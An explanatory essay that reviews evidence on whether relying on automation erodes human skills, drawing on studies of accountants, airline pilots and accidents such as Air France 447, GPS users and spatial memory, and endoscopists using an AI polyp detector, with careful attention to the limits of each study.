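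They recovered by studying the rules and working out the old program's logic. They copied its tax form into a spreadsheet and checked new calculations against its past results. They also wrote manuals together, took courses and bought advice from the company that had made the program.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, but only three had worked with both systems, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after. One accountant had done the work by hand before the program arrived and had forgotten how, while another had never learned. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* blurs this difference when it reports that the accountants had forgotten several routine tasks. The case is good evidence that a reliable system can hide a lack of skill for years, but much weaker evidence of how much skill anyone lost.

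*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later article on an accounting firm, describes a loop much like Krakauer's. Relying on software makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to what it does, neglect their own competence and check the results less. Their skill erodes, and they and their managers may not notice. The accounting manager in the 2018 study was glad that his staff understood the work again, but he also favoured automation because profit margins were so thin.

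## What has cockpit automation done to pilots' skills?

Airline pilots are easier to study than the Finnish accountants, whom nobody tested before or after they lost their software. Researchers can put pilots in a simulator, switch off the automatic systems one at a time and count the mistakes. Most of today's senior pilots also learned to fly by hand before they worked with much automation, so they had manual skills that could decline.

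### What each system takes over

A pilot flying on instruments has to scan the dials, decide how to move the controls, and move them. The pilot must also keep track of where the aircraft is and what the chart requires next, and recognise when a reading is wrong. An airliner has separate systems for these jobs:

- The flight director works out which control movements will keep the aircraft on its path and displays them as bars on the pilot's screen. The pilot can then steer by following the bars.
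- The autopilot moves the flight controls itself, and the autothrottle does the same with engine power.
- The flight management computer handles navigation. The pilots enter the whole route before departure, with its waypoints, altitudes and speeds. The computer then calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg when the last one ends.
- An alerting system monitors the instruments and engines, identifies failures and recommends what to do about many of them.

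"Hand-flying" can therefore mean different things. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the flight director on moves the controls without having to work out from the instruments how to move them. Pilots call it flying on raw data when they turn off the flight director as well, but even then they may be following a route that the flight management computer worked out.

The FAA has estimated that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, a US government audit. Pilots still exercise some of the mental skills during that time if they conscientiously keep track of what the automation does, as procedures require, for example by checking a new course against the chart.

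### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

In the classic 1971 study of how pilots forget, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without any flying. Their hand-eye skills had survived surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures, mental arithmetic and ability to picture the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. US rules on recent experience fit this pattern. Pilots can still fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

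Airline pilots fly regularly, so a study of pilots who have stopped flying can't show what automation does to their skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, in a full simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer. All had trained thoroughly in raw-data flying early in their careers, but only two still practised it even occasionally, and none still practised the older method of navigating by radio beacon.

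The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. A second pilot did what they asked, but had instructions not to point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well. On raw data, they strayed off course in one of 48 arrival assignments, and during the approach they kept within 300 feet of every assigned altitude. They had more trouble with the missed approach, where they failed to meet 12 of 32 speed assignments on raw data, against two of 32 with the flight director and autothrottle. (Casner and colleagues reverse this comparison in their text, but their table is clear.) Casner and colleagues describe the skills as largely intact but rusty, and cite a 2010 study of airline pilots by Ebbatson, Harris, Huddlestone and Sears that found similar rustiness. "Largely intact" is a generous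 description when pilots failed to meet more than a third of the speed assignments in a busy phase of flight. With only 16 pilots, several differences that did not reach statistical significance could still be real.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the radio beacon and 15 could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. They went wrong later, when they had to keep checking the chart and decide what came next:

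- Four never started a descent to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart.
- Four failed to set the final approach course.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they should have broken off the landing.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude.
- Six did not fly the published heading for the missed approach.

Only one pilot completed all three phases without a navigation error.

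Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the fault warnings and made instruments fail. In the first two failures, only the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, and correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
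| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 reached a stall warning |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. A device shakes the control column to warn pilots of an approaching stall. Half of the pilots had at most two of these warnings before they resolved the problem, but the other half had between four and 13. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power. Nearly all the pilots came close to stalling, even though almost all of them worked out that the airspeed readings were wrong. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, possibly because that training covered only a few familiar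 failures.

### Where their minds were

In a study by Casner and colleagues, an experimenter asked pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their reported thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when they flew on raw instrument data. The researchers suspected that pilots whose minds wander while the computer navigates stop following the flight, and so lose the mental skills that following it would maintain.

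Two correlations support this. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). A correlation of 0.56 means that differences in mind-wandering account for about 30% of the variation in errors. But with 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The correlations also don't establish the order of events. Years of daydreaming while the computer navigates may have weakened the pilots' skills, or pilots who still had the skills may have missed things because their minds wandered that day. Casner and colleagues measured thoughts and errors in the same five-hour visit, so they could not separate the two explanations.

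A larger gap is that nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, and no group from less automated aircraft flew the same exercises. Some of the pilots tested may never have coped well with a total loss of airspeed readings. They were also volunteers, who may be more confident than average, and a real copilot would have pointed out some of the mistakes. The study is good evidence that experienced pilots make serious errors when they have to do the mental work usually left to the computer, and that they have less trouble steering. It is weaker evidence that automation caused the errors, although the 1971 experiment, which measured people before and after, found the same difference between manual and mental skills.

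Casner and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for younger pilots whose early training gave less time to hand-eye skills, since these skills last if people learn them thoroughly at the start.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling.

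Only gentle corrections were needed to keep the aircraft almost level, but the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first fault.

Part of this looks like a lack of skill. The pilots' control movements were wrong for that altitude, and they did not anticipate how quickly a climb would use up their speed. But they had hardly had a chance to learn this. BEA found that they had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, always at low altitude and when they expected them. Pilots did not fly by hand at cruising altitude at all, and training did not make up for this. For this task, never-skilling describes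 the copilots better than deskilling does.

Much of the rest was confusion about what the systems were doing. The crew noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but no message told them why the autopilot had disconnected, and they did not connect the situation with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which includes switching off the flight director. They left it on, and its bars disappeared and came back several times, which may have made the bars seem trustworthy. At a critical point the bars indicated that the nose should go up. BEA thinks the pilot probably followed them, but this can't be confirmed.

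The stall warning was misleading too. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings it depended on. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

BEA did not regard the Air France crew as unusually poor. In earlier incidents with faulty speed readings, other pilots had also failed to react to stall warnings as expected, and had tended to think the warnings were false. The simulator results are consistent with this, since 15 of the 16 Boeing pilots identified the airspeed fault but 15 still reached a stall warning. Practice at hand-flying might have helped the Air France crew keep the aircraft level, but it would not have helped them understand why the warning stopped when they did the wrong thing.

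### Asiana 214

Four years later, on 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, hit a seawall and broke up on the airfield. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The crew had begun the approach too high. While trying to descend, they made mistakes with the automation that left them higher still, according to Code7700, a website for professional pilots. They then descended very fast and dropped below the correct path. The pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control. The crew believed the autothrottle would maintain their speed, but it was in a mode that would not. By the time they tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away, according to the Flight Safety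 Foundation, a non-profit.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanaged descent, unintended loss of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed, and delay in breaking off the landing. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director, which Boeing's documentation described inadequately. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had relied too much on systems without fully understanding how they interacted (Military Aerospace, 2014).

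According to this finding, the pilots' central mistake was about whether they or the autothrottle controlled the speed, and they could have made it without having lost the ability to steer. More hand-flying might have got them into the habit of watching the airspeed whatever the autothrottle was doing. A better explanation of the autothrottle's modes might have prevented the mistake. Neither of these accidents was only a matter of lost skill, so more practice would not be a complete remedy.

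### What a pile of accident reports can show

In 2019 the United States and three other countries asked ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, to study dependence on automation. Their paper, *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, cites a review of accidents worldwide from 2009 to 2016 that involved flight path management. Manual flying errors caused or contributed to 92% of them.

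An ICAO panel later studied automation, and ICAO published the panel's report as Circular 361. The report raised concerns about how training and airline operations treat automated and manual flight, according to a paper the United States submitted to ICAO's assembly in 2025.

Accident reports are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but they are weak evidence that dependence on automation causes accidents. The 92% comes only from accidents in which something had gone wrong with the flight path, so a high share of manual errors is to be expected. Automation also tends to disconnect when conditions are already bad, so pilots have to take over when flying is hardest. Reviewers also know that the flight ended badly when they look for signs of dependence. Finding such signs in half of all accident reports would mean little without knowing how often they appear on flights that land safely.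 Crews who depend heavily on automation but handle a failure well are seldom the subject of a long report.

Airline flying has become far safer since the 1960s, while automation spread. Regulators give automation much of the credit. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, explains that automation carries out routine procedures more precisely, reduces the opportunities for error and leaves pilots more time to monitor the flight. But engines, weather radar, ground-proximity warnings and training also improved, so the overall fall in accidents doesn't show how much automation contributed.

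Automation can make flying safer even while it makes pilots worse at taking over. In an invented example, pilots flying by hand crash 10 times in a million flights. With automation, they have to take over on only 100 of those flights, and at first they crash on two of the 100. Years later, out of practice, they crash on four. Their crash rate after taking over has doubled, but there are six fewer crashes per million flights than when pilots flew by hand. Two of the four crashes are due to lost skill, and regular practice might prevent them.

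The accident record is at least compatible with this. IATA, the airlines' trade association, notes in its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) that the rate of accidents in which pilots lose control in flight has fallen, but that they are still the leading cause of deaths.

### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

Many of the 5,650 pilots who answered an IATA survey said they had few opportunities to fly by hand. They most often chose not to because of bad weather (1,620 mentions) and poor visibility (1,417), followed by heavy traffic (700) and fatigue (567). It is sensible not to practise in these conditions, but automatic systems can also fail in them, so pilots may need to fly by hand in harder conditions than those they practise in.

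Hand-flying at cruising height is rarer still. Of 3,778 pilots who described their recent hand-flying, 168 had done any there. Rules in much of the world's airspace require the autopilot above a certain height, because aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. Telling pilots to practise more on ordinary flights therefore can't by itself close the gap that BEA identified after the Air France accident. They need to practise in a simulator, but IATA's respondents reported that simulator sessions seldom covered high-altitude cruise.

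Airline policy also matters, and it varies widely. In the Middle East and North Africa, 638 respondents said that their airline wanted the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off and off as late as possible, while 417 said that it encouraged hand-flying when conditions allowed. In Europe the figures were 158 and 894. Some pilots feared discipline because airlines check recorded flight data for deviations from the planned path, which are more likely when flying by hand.

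*Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), published by the trade publisher Halldale, describes the same fear in a later survey of airline training managers and chief pilots. The consultancy International Development of Technology questioned 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both figures). Some respondents said pilots avoided hand-flying because they didn't want to show up in the data as "the bad guys". Others had noticed that less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones. This resembles the loop in Krakauer's model, in which people with less skill rely more on the tool and so gain less skill.

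In the survey, 30% of the airlines admitted that they knew little about their own pilots' manual proficiency. That is worrying, but "crisis" is a strong word for it because the survey didn't measure the proficiency itself. For evidence on skill, the article cites flight data from one airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though their landings did not necessarily count as bad. It also reports that a senior instructor had trouble flying straight and level with less help from the flight computers. Neither observation includes an earlier measurement, so both could reflect a skill that was always weak.

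### What regulators ask for

In the United States, airline pilots must fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator when they first train and at regular intervals afterwards. These include arrivals and departures, slow flight, and recovery from a full stall. They also practise flying without reliable airspeed readings, when they must ignore the wrong readings and fly by the aircraft's pitch and power alone. The Air France crew faced this situation, although a pilot who knows that the failure is coming isn't surprised by it.

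The FAA went further in November 2022 with AC 120-123, an advisory circular on managing the flight path. According to AVweb's *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder*, the circular stresses manual skills, active monitoring of the automation and cooperation between the pilots. It also allows for extensive hand-flying on normal passenger flights.

EASA is more cautious. When it revised its bulletin in June 2025, it referred airlines to the American guidance but said they should carefully assess the conditions under which pilots practise with passengers on board. It encourages airlines to pick suitable occasions based on the weather, traffic, workload and crew's experience, and to write the conditions into their manuals. It also wants them to use flight data to see whether more hand-flying leads to more deviations. None of this is mandatory, and EASA judged that the problem did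 not justify a binding directive.

Practising hand-flying on passenger flights adds a small risk now in exchange for a better response to a rare failure later, and nobody has measured the risk or the benefit well enough to say how much practice is best. A simulator avoids the immediate risk but can't fully reproduce surprise, fatigue or real traffic. EASA's plan to monitor deviations would at least measure the added risk. But if pilots think the airline will use the data against them, they will go on avoiding the practice, so IATA recommends that airlines monitor hand-flying without using the results to punish pilots.

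Private pilots face a simpler version of the problem, often alone and with cheaper equipment. In a safety briefing, a US committee for general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, warned them about relying too heavily on autopilots. AVweb reports that the warning concerned accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. US general aviation has about 40 of these a year, and roughly half are fatal. An autopilot can hold the aircraft's height while ice builds up on the wings, so the pilot notices nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate. This is one of the dangers Bainbridge described in process plants. The committee recommended regular hand-flying, but it also credited better cockpit technology with reducing these accidents. Many of the other causes it listed, such as wires and flying by sight into cloud, have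 little to do with lost skill.

Some in the industry want fewer pilots in the cockpit. European regulators had earlier pressed ICAO to develop standards for airliners with a single pilot. After a three-year study, EASA concluded in 2025 that there was not enough evidence that such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots, the trade publication AFM reported in *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). It reached the same conclusion about a more modest plan, in which two pilots would handle take-off and landing and one would stay at the controls during the cruise. Its main concerns were that a lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. EASA does not expect single-pilot airliners within the next decade.

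## Does satellite navigation weaken the ability to find one's way?

The Boeing pilots Casner and colleagues tested could still steer fairly well, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Drivers now leave the same mental work to their phones. A satellite receiver calculates only its own position, and a navigation app then chooses the route and announces each turn. Researchers usually call the combination GPS, after the American satellite system.

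### A mental map or a list of turns

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two ways people find their way unaided. One is to learn where landmarks lie in relation to each other, which builds a mental map. Someone who knows that the station is north of the river and the market is east of the station can work out a new route when roadworks close a street. The other is to learn a sequence of turns, such as left at the church and right at the bank. This takes little thought on a daily commute, but it does not help after a wrong turn.

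The mental map depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people also need to remember events. The sequence of turns depends on the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to one of these regions impairs the way of navigating that depends on it and spares the other.

Dahmani and Bohbot compare following turn-by-turn directions to following a learned sequence, because both link an action to a place. But a commuter has to remember to turn left at the church, whereas the app gives the instruction every time. A driver who only follows the app's instructions practises neither method, though they may still learn the route after enough trips.

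### What people remember after following directions

In *Wayfinding with a GPS-based mobile navigation system*, Ishikawa, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008) had 66 people walk six short city routes, each with three turns. Twenty-two used a phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and 21 walked each route with a researcher before walking it alone. Jarrett (2008) reported in *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* that the GPS users stopped more often and walked further than the map users. The GPS users also sketched the routes and pointed back to the start less accurately than those who had first walked with a researcher.

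That last comparison is not quite fair, because the guided group had walked each route twice by the time they drew it. The phones were also unfamiliar, and their small screens could not always show the walker's position and destination together. The extra walking is therefore weak evidence about today's phones.

Another experiment, *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding*, comes closer to isolating the effect of planning. People whose device showed a route simply followed it, and were later worse at remembering the scenes they had passed than people who used a paper map with no route marked.

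Looking at a screen might explain some of this, since it draws attention away from the street. But *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving simulation in which spoken directions also made people worse at recognising scenes and slower to retrace the route. Distraction still seems to matter, because in another experiment a device that gave only the distance and direction of the goal also harmed memory, even though people chose their own turns. Dahmani and Bohbot think that disengagement from the surroundings causes most of the harm. If they are right, replacing the screen with a voice will solve only part of the problem.

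Brain scans show some of the mental work that people skip when they follow directions. For *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) trained 24 people in the streets of Soho, London. The next day, the volunteers watched ten films of journeys through the area while lying in a scanner. In five, they had to choose the shortest way to a destination at each junction, and in the other five, the researchers told them which button to press.

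Each time people entered a new street while navigating, activity at the back of the right hippocampus followed the change in the number of onward streets. When the film forced a detour, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex rose with the number of options to consider. Neither pattern appeared when people followed instructions. The same volunteers did both tasks in one visit, so the scans show that people don't do this planning while following instructions, not that they permanently lose the ability to plan.

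*Lost or lasting?* found that people who had walked a route once with a mobile map still remembered parts of it two years later, though less well than at first. Those who relied more on GPS remembered distances less well, but their reliance did not predict decline on the other measures.

### Do heavy users lose the skill?

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, to see whether GPS use has long-term effects. The drivers estimated how many hours they had used GPS in their lives, then found objects in virtual mazes without aid.

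One maze had 12 paths in six neighbouring pairs, and only one path in each pair led to an object. A person could learn that the correct path lay just beside the pyramids in the background, or learn to go left on seeing them. The researchers then paired the paths differently. A path that had been on the left might now be on the right, so people who had learned only "go left" made more mistakes.

Drivers with more hours of GPS use relied somewhat less on a mental map. They also drew poorer maps of a second maze and noticed fewer landmarks. However, they learned both mazes as quickly as drivers with fewer hours, and the correlations were weak. The strongest was −0.26, for landmarks noticed, so GPS hours accounted for about 7% of the variation in that measure.

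Only 13 of the 50 participants returned three years later. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a follow-up, and many of the participants, who were mostly students, had moved away or could not be reached. Among the 13, those who had used GPS more since the first tests had declined more on three of the 11 measures, including map drawing. The strongest correlation was −0.68, but its confidence interval ran from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. With so few people and so many measures, some of these results may be due to chance.

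People who navigate badly may also use GPS more because they need it. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely, because drivers who had spent more hours using GPS did not rate their sense of direction any lower. But those ratings were a poor measure of skill in their study. The ratings did not predict performance in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves highly made more mistakes after the paths changed. So a driver could be a poor navigator, use GPS for that reason and still report a good sense of direction.

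Ishikawa later found that people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently, even after he controlled for their self-rated sense of direction and their spatial aptitude. Topete and colleagues point out that his navigation test had only three trials, which may be too few to measure individual ability reliably.

The combined evidence is less alarming than the Montreal follow-up. *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. People who used GPS more knew slightly less about their surroundings and had a slightly poorer sense of direction. GPS use was not significantly related to wayfinding (getting from one place to another), according to *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* (Hedrih, 2024). Miola and colleagues judged that 69% of the studies had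 a high risk of bias, and most had measured people only once.

*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger study than the one in Montreal. It tested 822 people in the United States with Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game whose scores predict how well people find their way in real streets. This study also found no link between reliance on GPS and wayfinding. Hours of video gaming did predict scores, though gamers may have an advantage in any test that is itself a game. Participants averaged 26 years old, and a single test can't show whether any of them had declined. Still, the result agrees with the pooled studies. Heavy users may learn less about the places they pass through without becoming noticeably worse at reaching a destination.

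### Who uses it, and what they gain

Topete and colleagues found that less able navigators felt more dependent on GPS and used turn-by-turn directions more. That reliance could still weaken their skills, since people who avoid navigating get less practice, as in Krakauer's model of reliance on tools. Researchers could separate the effect of GPS on skill from the tendency of poor navigators to use it more by randomly assigning some drivers to do without directions for a year and testing everyone before and after.

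Many people also use GPS selectively. The participants in Topete's study adjusted their use to how well they knew an area, and most often wanted estimates of time and traffic. Even drivers who know an area perfectly can't know about a recent crash from memory.

Directions can make journeys possible for people who get lost easily. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 895 drivers with an average age of 71. The 82% who used GPS drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for the rest. Among people who did badly on a test of orientation, those who used GPS also drove more than those who didn't. More frequent users rated their sense of direction lower, but did no worse on the objective tests of navigation and memory.

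People who drive a lot have more reason to use GPS, so GPS may not have caused all of the extra travel. But older people often drive less when they find navigation hard, and driving helps them stay independent. That independence may be worth losing a little knowledge of street layouts. The evidence that GPS makes older drivers safer is weaker, because earlier research dealt mainly with their attitudes and how safe they felt, rather than crashes.

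### Learning 25,000 streets

London's taxi drivers learn to navigate from memory instead of relying on a machine. To get a licence, they must learn the layout of more than 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which often takes four years. In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed trainees through this period. Those who qualified gained grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies) at the back of the hippocampus. Trainees who failed and people who had not trained showed no such change.

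The study compared the same people before and after training, which makes it stronger evidence than a single scan of experienced drivers. But passing was not randomly assigned, and the trainees who passed may have studied harder or had brains that changed more readily. The study also followed people who were learning, so it doesn't show whether the hippocampus shrinks when someone starts using a navigation app.

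The expertise seems to come with weaknesses in other kinds of memory. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* describes earlier tests in which taxi drivers knew London better than bus drivers, who drive fixed routes. Yet taxi drivers did worse than other people at redrawing a complicated figure from memory and at learning where objects lay on a table. A person who skips years of street learning therefore lacks a specialised skill, but doesn't necessarily have a worse memory overall.

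### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a navigation failure that the crew of a cruise ship didn't notice. A motorist whose app fails can usually stop and ask the way, but the crew had nobody to ask. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board.

| Time | Event | The crew's response |
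|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:52 | The GPS antenna cable came apart and the receiver lost its signal | Nobody noticed |
| 10 June, 18:45 | An object appeared on the radar where the crew expected a buoy | The chief officer took it for that buoy without seeing it |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer did nothing |
| 21:45 | The captain asked about the next buoy | The second officer said he had seen it, but he had not |
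| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer did nothing |
| 22:25 | The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island | |

When the receiver lost its signal, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading and does not account for sideways drift. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on its screen, but the receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' console. The autopilot could not detect the change and went on using the positions as if they came from satellites. Wind and sea pushed the ship west for a day and a half, until it was 17 miles off its route, while the map on the console showed it on course.

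A loud alarm was supposed to sound if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. But the receiver and autopilot were now both using dead reckoning with the same speed and heading, so their positions agreed. Earlier signal failures had usually set off the alarm, and the officers had apparently come to rely on it. They showed a form of automation bias by taking its silence to mean that the signal was fine.

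The captain had ordered the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the marks on the chart repeated its error. The ship also had Loran-C, a radio system with transmitters on land, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to check the GPS position. He told investigators that he had reported seeing the buoy, though he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

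Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on the warnings, poor training by the cruise line and the design of the bridge system. It did not test whether the officers had lost any skill. They were experienced seamen, and reading a Loran-C display or increasing the radar's range would have taken moments. They needed the habit of checking sources against each other more than practice in an old technique.

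### Keeping a fallback

An enemy can also interfere with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the weak signals from the satellites, while spoofing replaces them with false ones so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. Spoofing is more dangerous because the display may look normal, as it did on the Royal Majesty. Ships and aircraft have encountered frequent interference around the Baltic and Black Seas since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

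This danger helps explain why the US Navy has returned to celestial navigation. A navigator measures the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time and calculates the ship's position, usually to within a few miles. The US Naval Academy brought back brief lessons in 2015, nearly two decades after it dropped the full course. Jamming does not affect a sextant, but clouds can hide the sun and stars. According to the Royal Majesty's log, the sky was cloudy on the day of the grounding, so a sextant might have been useless.

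A fallback can also be another machine. In April 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in Estonia, after GPS interference stopped two of its aircraft from landing. Flights resumed about a month later, when the airport had an approach that did not depend on GPS. The pilots still needed to know how to fly that approach, but they did not have to find the airport unaided.

A traveller's own knowledge is harder to replace in the Canadian Arctic, where Inuit traditionally find their way by the wind, snowdrift patterns and the sky. Dahmani and Bohbot cite research showing that the direct route on a GPS device is rarely the best one there, because it does not account for dangerous ground. Someone who has learned only to follow the device may be in danger even while it works, and in much greater danger if it breaks down.

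## Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

A doctor who misses a small growth in a patient's bowel may never hear about it, because the growth can take years to turn into cancer. Researchers therefore can't rely on doctors to notice a decline in their own skill. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where researchers can count how often doctors find growths.

### What the AI system does

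In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer and that can often be removed on the spot. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, doctors miss 20 to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of small or flat ones.

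An AI detector analyses the video as the doctor works and marks anything that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths. The doctor judges whether each marked spot is one. The detector can't mark what the camera doesn't show, so the doctor still has to expose the whole lining.

The usual measure of how well doctors search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three scores the same as a doctor who finds all four. The rate also depends heavily on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas.

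### Nineteen doctors in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI detector in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly three months before the installation with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the detector. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

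Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). After it was introduced, on days when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one (procedures with an adenoma divided by procedures without) were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

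Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, and more than the AI changed between them. Scientific American nevertheless presented their result as a sign of how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities.

### What else changed that winter

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarming symptoms changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69, so these differences do not explain the fall, but others might. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas. The first period ran through the autumn and the second through the winter, and the study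 included no earlier year to show whether detection usually dips in winter.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the doctors may have been overworked, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But those figures cover only diagnostic procedures, and the centres had room for more of them because screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A more serious gap, which Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, is that nobody recorded how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, and doctors who hurry find fewer growths.

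With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is better than on AI-off days but no better than before they had any AI. Their own searching may have become worse on both kinds of day, with the detector making up only part of the loss. Or the winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates however well the doctors searched.

Another objection concerns the study's secondary outcomes. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones (roughly, the larger or more abnormal) hardly changed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But these results are weak evidence against such a loss. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth that just missed statistical significance.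 The detection rate fell by a similar proportion. Advanced adenomas were so rare, at about six per 100 procedures, that the confidence interval allows for a fall of nearly half.

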